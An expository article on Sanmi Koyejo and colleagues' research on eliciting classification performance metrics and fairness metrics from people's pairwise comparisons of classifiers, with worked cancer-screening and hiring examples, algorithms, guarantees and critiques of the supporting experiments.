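# Sanmi Koyejo's research on choosing performance metrics from human preferences, and on fairness

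## Why choosing a metric is a question of values

Sanmi Koyejo is an assistant professor of computer science at Stanford University, where he leads the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research group (STAIR). Axios reported in *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) that Meta's Superintelligence Labs hired him in June 2026. His main collaborators on performance metrics have been Gaurush Hiranandani, Harikrishna Narasimhan, Ruta Mehta and Shant Boodaghians. He supervised Hiranandani's doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois.

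A classifier is a rule that assigns each case to a class, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". Before training one, a developer needs a performance metric, a formula that scores the classifier and determines how much each kind of error counts. Training then selects the rule with the best score, so if the metric suits the job badly, more data and better algorithms will not help. Koyejo and his co-authors propose metric elicitation, which infers the metric from a person's choices between pairs of classifiers.

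### What accuracy leaves out

Most developers start from accuracy, the share of cases the classifier gets right. Koyejo (2020) argued in a Caltech talk, *Algorithms for Eliciting Machine Learning Metrics*, that such defaults may miss the trade-offs that matter in a given problem. But in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018) found "scant formal guidance" for practitioners on choosing a metric beyond a few common ones, and even less on choosing one that reflects their own preferences.

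Suppose 1,000 patients take a test and 100 of them have cancer. Classifier A finds 60 of the cancers and raises 10 false alarms, while classifier B finds 95 and raises 90. A confusion matrix, the standard way to present such results, is a table of how often each true class receives each predicted class. With two classes it has four entries, written here as shares of all 1,000 patients.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
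|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): cancers found | 0.060 | 0.095 |
| False negatives (FN): cancers missed | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| False positives (FP): false alarms | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| True negatives (TN): healthy patients cleared | 0.890 | 0.810 |
| Accuracy: TP + TN | 0.950 | 0.905 |
| Weighted score: 0.8 TP + 0.2 TN | 0.226 | 0.238 |

A has the higher accuracy, 95% to B's 90.5%, although it misses 40 cancers and B misses five. A classifier that told every patient they were healthy would score 90%, half a point below B. Accuracy gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight, and nobody had to decide on that weighting because it is built into the formula.

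The difference is easier to see in predictive rates, which are the same entries taken within each true class. A finds 60% of the cancers and B finds 95%, but A raises a false alarm for about 1% of healthy patients and B for 10%. Koyejo's slides for his Stanford students, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, give a more extreme example. One classifier is 94.1% accurate, with 90% false positives and 5% false negatives, and another is 80.1% accurate, with 10% and 20%. If these are rates within each class, both sets of figures fit a population where about 99% of cases are positive. Negatives are then so rare that the more accurate classifier can get 90% of them wrong with little effect on its accuracy. Which classifier to use depends on the job. In cancer diagnosis, a false negative can lead to a patient's death, whereas in predicting whether an offender will re-offend, a false positive can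 keep someone in prison for too long.

The slides also cite the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, as a warning. Entrants competed to minimize root-mean-square error, which measures how far predicted ratings are from real ones. Cremonesi, Koren and Turrin found in 2010 that success on this measure did not translate well into picking the few top recommendations that viewers see.

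### The linear metric

The last row of the table is a linear metric, a weighted sum of confusion-matrix entries. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, give its simplest form, with a single adjustable number $a$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = a \cdot TN + (1-a) \cdot TP$$

This formula accounts for errors even though neither FN nor FP appears in it. The share of patients who have cancer is fixed, so every extra cancer found is one fewer missed, and rewarding true positives is equivalent to penalizing false negatives. The same holds for true negatives and false alarms, so the four weights reduce to two. Multiplying both by the same positive number never changes which classifier scores higher, so they can be scaled to sum to one, which leaves only one number to choose.

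With $a = 0.2$, B wins by 0.238 to 0.226. With $a = 0.5$, the metric ranks classifiers exactly as accuracy does, and A wins. B finds 35 more cancers than A but raises 80 more false alarms, so B wins only if a missed cancer is more than 80/35, or about 2.3, times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to $a$ below about 0.30. The patient records can't show whether the right ratio is above or below 2.3. Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, describes a doctor weighing the side effects of treating healthy patients against the death rate among sick patients who go untreated. Researchers can estimate both, but choosing a metric also requires deciding how many cases of side effects are as bad as one death, which is a question of values.

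### From weights to a threshold

The number $a$ also determines how the best classifier treats each patient. Take someone whose probability of having cancer is $p$. Predicting "cancer" earns $1-a$ if the patient does have it, so the expected gain is $(1-a)p$. Predicting "no cancer" earns $a$ if the patient is healthy, for an expected gain of $a(1-p)$. "Cancer" is therefore the better prediction when

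$$(1-a)p \ge a(1-p)$$

Multiplied out, this is $p - ap \ge a - ap$. The term $ap$ drops from both sides and leaves

$$p \ge a$$

The total score is the sum of what each patient contributes, so making the best choice for every patient gives the best total. The rule "predict cancer when the probability is at least $a$" is therefore the Bayes-optimal classifier, the one that scores best on the metric when the true probabilities are known, and the cut-off $a$ is called the threshold. Hiranandani and colleagues prove more generally that for any positive weights $m_{11}$ on true positives and $m_{00}$ on true negatives, the threshold is $m_{00}/(m_{11}+m_{00})$. For weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the threshold is 20%.

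If ten patients each have a 30% chance of cancer, a classifier using accuracy's 50% threshold sends all ten home, and on average three of them have cancer. Under the 0.8 and 0.2 weights, it flags all ten, which causes seven false alarms on average. Those weights count a missed cancer as four false alarms, so flagging everyone avoids a loss of twelve units and adds a loss of seven.

Linear metrics of this kind therefore correspond one to one with thresholds. Ali and colleagues conclude that to learn a doctor's metric, it is enough to find the threshold whose results the doctor likes best, and the elicitation algorithm relies on this. The correspondence also means that a hospital that would rather not choose a metric still ends up with one. If it leaves its software at a 50% cut-off, it is treating a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm.

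The derivation assumes that $p$ is accurate. In practice $p$ is a model's estimate, and if the estimates are too high or too low, a threshold that matches the doctor's values will still flag the wrong patients. The derivation also assumes a linear metric, which treats the fortieth missed cancer as exactly as bad as the first. Some popular metrics are not linear. The F-measure, which balances the share of cancers found against the share of alarms that are correct, is a ratio of two weighted sums, and Hiranandani and colleagues treat such ratios separately. Any metric computed only from the confusion matrix gives the same score to two classifiers with the same four entries, even if one misses slow-growing tumours and the other misses aggressive ones.

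### Fairness adds more choices

A single confusion matrix for the whole population can hide large differences between groups. Group fairness requires chosen rates to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups such as men and women, and there are several rates to choose from. Demographic parity requires equal shares of positive predictions, so a classifier that selects 30% of male job applicants should also select 30% of female applicants. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so the classifier should select the same share of suitable men as of suitable women. Under either definition, the fairness violation measures how far the groups' rates differ.

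Equal opportunity and demographic parity can conflict even when the classifier makes no mistakes. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 suitable people in the first and 20 in the second. A perfect classifier selects only those 70 people. Its true positive rate is 100% in both groups, so equal opportunity holds, but it selects 50% of the first group and 20% of the second, so demographic parity does not. To satisfy demographic parity with the same 70 places, it would have to select 35 people from each group, rejecting at least 15 suitable applicants in the first and accepting at least 15 unsuitable ones in the second. It could satisfy both definitions by selecting 35 suitable people from the first group and 14 suitable and 21 unsuitable people from the second, but this would reject six more suitable applicants than demographic parity alone requires.

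The right definition of fairness depends on the case. In breast cancer screening, demographic parity would mean flagging the same share of men as of women, though the disease is far rarer in men. In hiring, an employer who suspects that past records of who was "suitable" reflect discrimination has a good reason to compare the share of each group selected, because calculating the true positive rate assumes those records are correct.

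Koyejo's slides cite COMPAS, a system for predicting which criminal defendants will re-offend. It was calibrated for equal accuracy across demographic groups, but the news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk label and then not re-offend. This can happen even when accuracy is equal, because two groups can have the same overall error rate but very different kinds of error. Hiranandani writes that common fairness metrics "often lead to contradictory outcomes", and proposes asking groups of ethicists or other relevant decision-makers to choose among them. They would have to pick which rates to equalise and decide how much predictive performance to give up to bring those rates closer together, since the data cannot determine that trade-off either.

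### Inferring the metric from choices

Koyejo came to the problem through engineering. According to TWIML's *Metric Elicitation and Robust Distributed Learning with Sanmi Koyejo* (2020), the notes to a podcast interview, he and his colleagues first worked out how to build classifiers for more complicated metrics, starting with weighted sums, then ratios such as the F-measure, and finally almost any function of the confusion matrix. Once they could do this, people began asking him which metric to pick.

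Koyejo proposes learning the metric from people who understand the consequences. A doctor knows the effects of a wrong diagnosis, such as treatment costs and side effects, but would struggle to write that knowledge down as a formula. The slides for his students define a metric as "a quantitative description of tradeoffs", and elicitation tries to recover that description from the doctor's decisions. The interview notes compare elicitation to an eye exam, in which the optician asks only which of two lenses looks clearer, not what prescription the patient needs. Hiranandani and colleagues explain that asking for comparisons is safer because people are often inaccurate when stating preferences in absolute terms.

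This research calls whoever answers the questions the oracle, which need not be one person. In the 2020 Caltech talk, Koyejo spoke of an expert or a panel of experts. Hiranandani and colleagues add that a population of users plays this role in A/B testing, where a company shows different versions of a product to different users and keeps the version that does better. Economists have long inferred what people want in a similar way, from what they buy, but their standard methods rely on prices, which confusion matrices don't have.

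Inverse reinforcement learning is more closely related to metric elicitation, since it also infers a hidden reward function, often from human behaviour. According to the interview notes, Koyejo thinks inverse reinforcement learning focuses more on reproducing the behaviour, while metric elicitation aims to get the reward function itself right, because a correct metric carries over to new data and new learning methods. The cancer example supports his view. Classifier B flags 185 patients in 1,000, and copying that proportion at a clinic where cancer is rare would be a mistake, but a doctor who thinks a missed cancer is four times as bad as a false alarm can hold that view at both places.

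All of this assumes that the doctor already has a stable set of weights and that the choices reveal it. Hiranandani and colleagues call the metric "innate", which is a strong word, since many doctors may never have considered the trade-off as a ratio and some might well form their view while answering.

Koyejo has continued to raise this concern in recent years, but mostly without mentioning metric elicitation. Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *Research Topics*, his group's research page (updated August 2025), still describes elicitation as a way to find metrics that "capture stakeholder preferences", but lists it under earlier research, apart from the group's current projects on alignment. Astrobites' *Meet the AAS 248 Plenary Speakers* (June 2026), an interview about AI in science, paraphrases him as saying that scientists understand which mistakes matter and that nobody can simply hand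 such decisions to algorithms. TIME's *Sanmi Koyejo* (August 2026) quotes him on the need for a hospital, a school district or a regulator to be able to ask whether an evaluation "means anything in their setting". Both remarks are about testing AI systems and neither mentions elicitation, so they are evidence only that he still thinks a score has to reflect what matters to the people who rely on it.

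### Metric elicitation among other ways of learning preferences

Koyejo has taught metric elicitation at Stanford as part of a broader course on learning from human preferences. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (Koyejo and Truong, 2024), the course overview for autumn 2024, places it after choice models, which describe statistically how people pick among options, and active learning, which covers methods for deciding what to ask next. Duelling bandits, algorithms that learn which option to use from repeated head-to-head comparisons, follow it.

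The Stanford slides for the textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* show that metric elicitation is mathematically close to training language models on human preferences. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, every option has a score, and the probability that a person prefers one option to another depends on the difference between their scores. When the options are two answers from a language model, the scores depend on a great many unknown quantities. Direct preference optimisation, a common way to train such models, adjusts the model so that it favours the answers people chose. In metric elicitation, the options are classifiers, each described by two known numbers, TP (true positives) and TN (true negatives), and the only unknowns are the weights a person puts on them. Metric elicitation is therefore a very small problem of the same kind and takes few questions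 to solve.

Someone who compares two confusion matrices judges what a system will do to a whole population of patients or defendants, which is closer to setting a policy than judging individual chatbot answers is. Stanford's course *CS329H Machine Learning from Human Preferences* has moved towards language models. Its 2026 schedule has sessions on reinforcement learning from human feedback, direct preference optimisation and active elicitation for language models, and none named after metric elicitation.

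Koyejo links preference learning to values most explicitly in Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a textbook he wrote with Sang Truong and Andreas Haupt. The introduction presents human feedback as an alternative to fixing a system's goal by hand, and says a later chapter will cover how technical choices at each stage embed value judgments. The final chapter discusses the limits more openly than the early papers on elicitation did. It says that preference learning is "not value-neutral" and does not solve the alignment problem by itself, because someone still has to decide whose preferences to learn from, how to combine them when people disagree, and when to override them.

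## Cancer diagnosis: recovering one person's error costs

A doctor may be sure that a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm but unable to say how many times worse. In 2018, Hiranandani and colleagues published a way to find her ideal threshold $a$, which determines that ratio, from her choices between pairs of classifiers.

Ratings would be less accurate than choices and harder to interpret. Two doctors with identical priorities could rate the same classifier 6 and 9 out of 10, yet they would make the same choice between any two classifiers. The pairs have to be realistic, because every doctor would pick a classifier that finds all the cancers and raises no false alarms, and we would learn nothing from that choice about how she weighs missed cancers against false alarms. The method therefore uses only confusion matrices that some classifier can produce from the available data, and the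 shape of the set of these matrices allows it to ask few questions.

### Why preference has a single peak

Each classifier can be plotted as a point on a graph, with TP on the horizontal axis and TN on the vertical. If 10% of patients have cancer, a classifier that flags nobody sits at (0, 0.9) and one that flags everybody sits at (0.1, 0). If a hospital tosses a fair coin for each patient, using classifier A from the earlier table on heads and classifier B on tails, its average TP is 0.0775 and its average TN is 0.850, exactly halfway between A and B. A biased coin can give any other point on the line between them. The set of achievable matrices is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

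Threshold classifiers form the upper edge of this set. A hospital that can flag only a fixed number of patients finds the most cancers by flagging those with the highest probabilities, which is what a threshold does. Hiranandani and colleagues assume that patients' probabilities cover the whole range without gaps and that no large group shares a single value, so the edge curves everywhere. A linear metric gives equal scores along parallel lines, and the highest of these lines that still reaches the set touches the curved edge at only one point.

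The same result follows from tracking the score as the threshold rises. Moving the threshold just past $t$ switches patients with probability $t$ from "cancer" to "no cancer". By the expected gains behind the threshold rule, each switch changes the score by $a-t$. If $f(t)$ is the density of patients at that probability, then

$$\frac{d(\text{score})}{dt} = f(t)\,(a-t)$$

The score rises as the threshold increases to $a$, then falls as it increases further. So if the doctor prefers the results at a threshold of 0.25 to those at 0.5, her ideal threshold must be below 0.5.

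### Halving the interval

The 2018 algorithm searches over the angle of the metric's weights, but Ali and colleagues describe an equivalent version that searches over thresholds directly. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and marks five evenly spaced thresholds, including the two ends. The doctor makes four comparisons, one for each neighbouring pair. If her preference peaks at either of the two lowest thresholds, the algorithm keeps the lower half of the interval. If it peaks at the middle threshold, the algorithm keeps the middle half, and otherwise it keeps the upper half. It repeats these steps until the interval is no wider than a chosen tolerance, $\varepsilon$, and returns the midpoint.

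Here is the search when a doctor's ideal threshold is 0.145 and the tolerance is 0.05. The example assumes she prefers whichever threshold is closer to her ideal, which holds when patients are spread evenly across the probabilities.

| Round | Thresholds compared | Favourite | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 to 0.25 |
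| 3 | 0, 0.0625, 0.125, 0.1875, 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 to 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0.0625, 0.094, 0.125, 0.156, 0.1875 | 0.156 | 0.125 to 0.1875 |
| 5 | 0.125, 0.141, 0.156, 0.172, 0.1875 | 0.141 | 0.125 to 0.156 |

The midpoint of the final interval is 0.141, so the recovered metric is 0.141 TN + 0.859 TP, and a missed cancer counts as much as about six false alarms. The ends of the interval correspond to ratios of 7 and 5.4. If the doctor's ideal weight were exactly 0.14, the doctor would find 0.125 and 0.156 almost equally good in round four. If the doctor chose 0.125, the interval would run from 0.094 to 0.156, and round five would then lead to the same final answer.

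Five rounds of four comparisons make 20 questions. Hiranandani notes in his thesis that three per round are enough in practice, for a total of 15. Two per round would be enough if the answers were perfectly consistent, because the comparisons on either side of the middle threshold show which half to keep. The extra questions can reveal inconsistent answers. Even a consistent doctor's answers may appear inconsistent, because a small dataset produces a stepped edge instead of a smooth curve.

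### Guarantees and simulated tests

Each round halves the interval, so the number of questions grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Reducing the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the maximum from 20 questions to 32. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate of growth. This is because each answer has two possible values, so $n$ answers can distinguish at most $2^n$ cases. Telling apart 20 intervals of width 0.05 takes at least five answers, so a better method could save some questions without changing the rate of growth.

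The guarantee also allows for some wrong answers. The doctor may choose wrongly whenever the two classifiers' scores differ by less than some amount $\varepsilon_\Omega$, but she must choose correctly otherwise. When the two weights are scaled so that their squares sum to one, the error in either weight is at most

$$\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon + \frac{2}{k_0}\sqrt{2k_1\varepsilon_\Omega}$$

where $k_0$ and $k_1$ are lower and upper bounds on the density of patients near the ideal threshold. The square root appears because the score is nearly flat around its peak. In the evenly spread example, using a threshold $t$ instead of $a$ lowers the score by $(t-a)^2/2$. If the doctor can't notice a difference of 0.001, roughly one extra cancer found per 1,000 patients, she can't tell her ideal threshold of 0.145 from 0.10 or 0.19.

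This model understates human error, because people also make mistakes on easy questions when they are tired or misread a chart. The search can't correct such a mistake later, because it never returns to thresholds it has discarded. If the doctor wrongly prefers 0.5 to 0.25 in the first round, the final threshold can't be below 0.25, and the recovered ratio can't exceed three false alarms per missed cancer.

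In the 2018 experiments, a program with a known metric answered every question. On synthetic data, with a tolerance of 0.02 radians (about one degree) in the angle of the weights, the algorithm recovered eight metrics almost exactly. Hiranandani and colleagues then tried 28 metrics on two real datasets, one with 569 breast tumours and the other, called Magic, with 19,020 gamma-ray astronomy records. Half the metrics rewarded correct predictions and half rewarded errors. The table shows the share of metrics that the algorithm failed to recover within each tolerance, under one of the two settings they used for the probability model.

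| Tolerance (radians) | Magic | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 57% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 43% |
| 0.08 | 7% | 21% |
| 0.11 | 0% | 7% |

Under the other setting, the failure rates at 0.11 radians were 7% and 43%. The program's answers contained no deliberate mistakes, so these failures come from limited data. With few patients, many thresholds give the same confusion matrix, and the search gets stuck at the nearest available matrix.

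At the loosest tolerance, an error of 0.11 radians, the recovered threshold for a doctor whose ideal threshold is 0.145 could be anywhere from 0.055 to 0.22. This doctor considers one missed cancer about as bad as six false alarms, but the recovered ratio could be as low as 3.5 or as high as 17.

### Ratios, more classes and other costs

Hiranandani and colleagues recover a ratio metric such as F1, the most common form of the F-measure, by running the search twice, once for the person's favourite classifier and once for their least favourite. Each search finds a line that touches the edge of the achievable set, and each line fixes all but one of the weights. A computer then tries values for the missing weight until the two resulting formulas agree, up to a constant multiple, on 2,000 confusion matrices. This step needs no further questions.

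The recovered weights can look badly wrong. One of the simulated metrics was

$$\frac{0.60\,TP + 0.40\,TN}{0.40\,TP + 0.20\,TN + 0.20}$$

On the Magic dataset, the method recovered numerator weights of 0.16 and 0.84, while the true weights were 0.60 and 0.40. Hiranandani and colleagues still count this as a success, because two ratios with different weights can be nearly proportional and so rank classifiers in almost the same way. Along the upper edge, the ratio of the recovered score to the true score averaged 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

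That defence is fair if the only aim is to choose a classifier for the same dataset, although different classifiers scored best on the true and recovered metrics in two of the six Magic tests. But anyone who read the weights as priorities would get the priorities backwards. A hospital with different patients would also have a different edge, and the two formulas might not stay proportional along it. In the test on F1, the researchers supplied the numerator in advance.

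Diagnosis often involves more than two classes, such as several types of cancer. *Multiclass Performance Metric Elicitation* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) gives one algorithm for people who care only about how often the classifier gets each class right, and another for people who also care which wrong class it predicts. The first algorithm compares class 1 with each other class in turn, using classifiers that predict just those two. At a tolerance of 0.01, this took 56 questions for three classes and 84 for four.

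When every kind of mistake has its own weight, three classes need six weights and four need twelve. The edge of the achievable set can then have flat stretches, so the algorithm searches the surface of a sphere inside the set, adjusting one angle at a time. The search took 320 questions for three classes and 704 for four. At ten seconds a question, 704 questions would take almost two hours of a doctor's time.

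NeurIPS published its reviews of *Multiclass Performance Metric Elicitation* (2019). One reviewer called the experiments weak and objected that they didn't compare the method with any alternative, not even asking random questions. Another pointed out that if neighbouring thresholds tie, the peak could go undetected between them, however many points the algorithm compares. Hiranandani and colleagues answered mainly that preference has a single peak, but the reviewer remained unconvinced.

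A confusion matrix also leaves out features such as a classifier's price and response time. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, by Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025), adds terms for them. The four Stanford researchers, who do not include Koyejo, recovered the weights to two decimal places in each of four synthetic tests. They used 120 questions for two classes with two extra features, and 200 for three classes with three extra features.

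For these tests they assumed that accuracy trades off against each cost along a quarter of an ellipse, which let the algorithm construct any classifier it needed. A hospital choosing among a few real products has no such curve, and Bhateja and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm would not apply if it could use only existing classifiers. The algorithm also requires each feature to have a constant value per unit, so it can't represent a doctor who doesn't mind waiting two seconds for a result but finds ten unacceptable.

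### The study with ten people

Ali and colleagues ran the first reported test with people and presented it as a workshop poster at NeurIPS in 2022. The ten participants were aged 25 to 28, and all had at least some graduate education. Five had no knowledge of machine learning, three were beginners and two were intermediate. Five reported no healthcare knowledge, two reported some and three did not answer. Nothing in these records suggests that any was a clinician.

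The researchers trained a model on half of a 699-case breast cancer dataset and used the other half to calculate a confusion matrix at each of 10,001 thresholds. About 35% of the cases were malignant, a far higher share than a screening clinic would see. According to Hiranandani's thesis, the team fitted a smooth curve to the results so that steps in the edge they formed would not stall the search.

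Participants joined by video call and shared their screens. The interface explained the task and tested whether they could read the charts. It then showed two computer systems side by side, each with a flow chart and a bar chart of its results for 100 patients, above buttons reading "I prefer this one". The search ran in the background with a tolerance of 0.05. After it finished, each participant answered 15 more comparisons between randomly chosen matrices, without knowing that the search was over. Ali and colleagues checked how often the participant chose the matrix with the better score under the recovered metric.

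| Participants | Weight on TP | Weight on TN | False alarms per missed cancer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.969 | 0.031 | 31 | 87%, 100% |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 7 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
| 3 | 0.859 | 0.141 | 6.1 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 1 | 0.672 | 0.328 | 2.0 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.641 | 0.359 | 1.8 | 87% |

All ten gave missed cancers more weight, and six had a ratio of 6 or 7. Agreement was above 85% for nine of the ten. The ratios at the top of the table are much less precise than they look, because a tolerance of 0.05 is coarse when the threshold is close to zero. The two participants with a reported threshold of 0.031 could have ratios anywhere from 20 to 63, because 0.031 is the midpoint of an interval from 0.016 to 0.047.

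Ali and colleagues acknowledge that without a baseline they can't tell how good these agreement rates are. The way the team chose the test pairs allows a rough estimate of one. Both matrices in each pair came from a circle in the middle of the achievable set. If they were drawn evenly from it, one classifier was better on both TP and TN in about half the pairs, and any sensible metric would choose it. For someone whose true weights are 0.859 and 0.141, accuracy would make the right choice in about 80% of pairs, and a rule that counted only missed cancers would do so in about 95%. The recovered metrics matched 136 of the 150 choices, or 91%. That is probably better than accuracy would have done, but it isn't enough to establish that a participant's ratio of weights was six rather than sixty.

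The interviews afterwards give better support for asking people to compare charts. Every participant said missing a cancer was worse than raising a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that choosing between two charts was easier. One described the trade-off without giving a number, saying they tried to reduce missed cancers, but "not when very large number of false positives were there". The researchers also noticed, but did not measure, that people took longer over close pairs, as the error model would predict.

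Other comments suggest that participants may not have had a fixed ratio for the search to find. Some wanted to know the stage of the cancer, and some asked about the financial and emotional burden of a false alarm and the side effects of treatment. Their preferences might have changed with that information. The study did not repeat the search with the same people, so it can't show whether they would have reached the same weights on another day.

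Hiranandani's thesis included plans for a larger study, but none appears to have followed, and later research with people has addressed somewhat different questions. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025), a crowdsourcing study about job matching, sorted participants into five groups by the metrics they preferred. Some groups put more weight on sensitivity (the share of actual positives found), and others on specificity (the share of actual negatives correctly identified). The study does not appear to have tested the binary search.

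In *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026) question the use of confusion matrices at all, arguing that non-experts may find proportions hard to compare. Their method shows the user actual cases with each classifier's predictions, and is meant for classifiers that can name several possible classes when uncertain. In tests on six datasets, no comparison needed more than 12 cases. A doctor could review 12 patients quickly, but so small a sample has to be chosen carefully to represent the trade-off. Lopes de Souza and colleagues also used a simulated user, and say the most obvious next step is to run experiments with real people.

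## Recovering a fairness metric from comparisons

A fairness metric has more unknowns than a doctor's threshold. Besides weighing each kind of error, someone has to decide which differences between groups matter and how many extra errors to accept to reduce them. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo, 2020) gives a method for recovering all these preferences from comparisons between pairs of classifiers.

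### One formula for errors and gaps

Their metric is a cost, so lower scores are better. For two groups it is

$$\text{cost} = (1-\lambda)\sum_i a_i r_i + \lambda \sum_i b_i\,|r_i^1 - r_i^2|$$

Here $r_i$ is the overall rate of one kind of error, such as the share of suitable job applicants whom the classifier rejects, and $r_i^1$ and $r_i^2$ are the same rate within each group. The weights $a_i$ set how much each kind of error counts, and the weights $b_i$ set how much each gap between the groups counts. Each set of weights is scaled so that its squares sum to one. $\lambda$, which is between 0 and 1, sets the balance between errors and gaps. With more than two groups, the formula adds up the gaps for every pair of groups, and each pair can have its own weights.

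Suppose an employer weights misses (suitable applicants rejected) at 0.8 and false alarms (unsuitable applicants selected) at 0.6, and for fairness counts only the gap in misses between two groups. The groups have equal numbers of suitable applicants and equal numbers of unsuitable ones.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, group 1 and group 2 | 10%, 30% | 22%, 22% |
| False alarms, group 1 and group 2 | 20%, 10% | 22%, 22% |
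| Weighted error rates | 0.250 | 0.308 |
| Gap in misses | 0.20 | 0 |
| Cost | 0.250 − 0.050λ | 0.308 − 0.308λ |

The costs are equal when $\lambda = 0.058/0.258$, or about 0.22. An employer with a lower $\lambda$ prefers A, and one with a higher $\lambda$ prefers B. B closes the gap partly by treating group 1 worse. Out of every 100 suitable applicants in each group, B rejects 12 more from group 1 and 8 fewer from group 2 than A does. It also selects more unsuitable people from both groups.

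### Isolating the unknowns

Because the formula uses absolute values, a gap counts against a classifier whichever group is worse off. The metric therefore has a kink where the groups' rates are equal, and the search for linear metrics fails across a kink. Hiranandani and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only about classifiers on one side of the kink. They also assume that each group can have its own classifier, which lets them set the groups' rates separately.

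The first comparisons use classifiers that give both groups the same rates. Every gap between the groups is then zero, so the cost reduces to $(1-\lambda)$ times the weighted errors. The factor $(1-\lambda)$ is the same for both classifiers in a comparison, so the answers depend only on the error weights. These weights can be recovered with a binary search like the one used for the cancer costs.

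To find the gap weights, they give group 2 a trivial classifier that selects everybody. It has no misses and 100% false alarms, so no classifier for group 1 can have fewer misses or more false alarms. They therefore know the direction of each gap in advance and can drop the absolute value bars, which makes the cost a weighted sum of group 1's two error rates. For the employer above with $\lambda = 0.5$, the weights are 0.70 on misses and 0.15 on false alarms. The error weights alone would give a ratio of 0.8 to 0.6, so the extra weight on misses must come from the gap.

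A single ratio can't determine two gap weights, so the method repeats the search with a classifier that selects nobody from group 2. The weights are now −0.30 and 0.15, and the two ratios together show that all the weight is on the gap in misses. With more than two groups, the method gives trivial classifiers to different subsets of the groups and solves the resulting equations together.

Finally, the method searches for $\lambda$. All groups except group 1 get a coin toss, with error rates of 50%, and group 1 gets a classifier with error rates of at least 50%, so the directions of the gaps are again known. For each candidate $\lambda$, the algorithm works out which of these classifiers an employer with that value would find worst. If the candidate is the true $\lambda$, this is also the classifier that the actual employer finds worst. Candidates further from the true value in either direction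 give classifiers that the employer finds less bad, so there is a single peak, which another binary search can find. The equations for the gap weights are already enough to calculate $\lambda$ without this search. In the example, they give $\lambda/(1-\lambda) = 1$.

The negative weight of −0.30 means that when the classifier rejects everyone in group 2, this employer should prefer it to reject a larger number of suitable people from group 1, because that narrows the gap. With these weights, the same is true of any employer whose $\lambda$ is above 0.29. Many people who care about equality would refuse that choice, so their answers would not fit the formula, and the search would return a metric that misrepresents them.

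### Guarantees and simulated tests

Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of questions grows linearly with the number of unknown weights and only logarithmically with the precision required. As in the cancer case, the employer may answer wrongly when two classifiers score nearly the same on the employer's metric. The proof requires $\lambda$ to be strictly between 0 and 1 and every error weight to be above some minimum, so it doesn't cover someone who is indifferent to false alarms.

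Apart from the trivial ones, all the classifiers in the searches for error and gap weights come from a sphere of achievable rates centred on those of a coin toss. The sphere must fit within the rates achievable for every group. If the data predict outcomes poorly for even one group, the sphere shrinks, the classifiers in each pair become more alike, and mistaken answers distort the whole recovered metric more.

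In their first experiment, Hiranandani and colleagues generated 100 random metrics for each combination of two to five classes and two to five groups. A program answered the comparisons according to each metric, and the method recovered weights close to the true ones. The errors in the gap weights grew with the number of classes and the number of groups. The sphere had a radius of 0.2, so with two classes its error rates ran from 30% to 70%. An employer choosing between real products with error rates of 10% or 20% would have to answer questions about much worse ones, and the method relies on the employer having the same priorities in both ranges.

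The second experiment tested whether the recovered metrics rank real classifiers correctly. The researchers trained 100 classifiers on each of four datasets, on credit default, income, crime and wine. In the wine dataset, the groups were colours of wine. They ranked the classifiers by 100 random metrics, then by the recovered versions of those metrics and by common defaults. The recovered metrics gave almost perfect rankings. The defaults did worse, even when their weights were in the right order of importance. Metrics with default weights and a recovered $\lambda$ also did worse.

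These results show that the procedure works when the respondent's preferences have exactly the assumed form. They can't show whether people's preferences do.

### How many questions it takes

Hiranandani and colleagues use $16(q-1)\log_2(\pi/2\varepsilon)$ questions per linear search, where $q$ is the number of error rates and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The search for $\lambda$ takes another $4\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. The totals below are for their tolerance of 0.001.

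| Classes | Groups | Linear searches | Questions | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | about 550 | 1.5 hours |
| 2 | 4 | 13 | about 2,250 | 6 hours |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | about 6,000 | 17 hours |
| 5 | 5 | 21 | about 68,000 | 190 hours |

The simplest case needs fewer questions than the formula gives. The number 16 comes from four questions per round and four passes through the unknown angles, but with two classes there is only one angle, so a consistent respondent needs one pass. That reduces 550 questions to about 170, or to about 80 at the tolerance of 0.05 that Ali and colleagues used in their study with ten people. Eighty questions is a reasonable number to ask, and four groups would take only about 280 at the same tolerance. The number becomes unreasonable with more classes, because each search has several angles and needs repeated passes. Three classes and three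 groups would take about 2,800 questions even at 0.05, or nearly eight hours at ten seconds per question.

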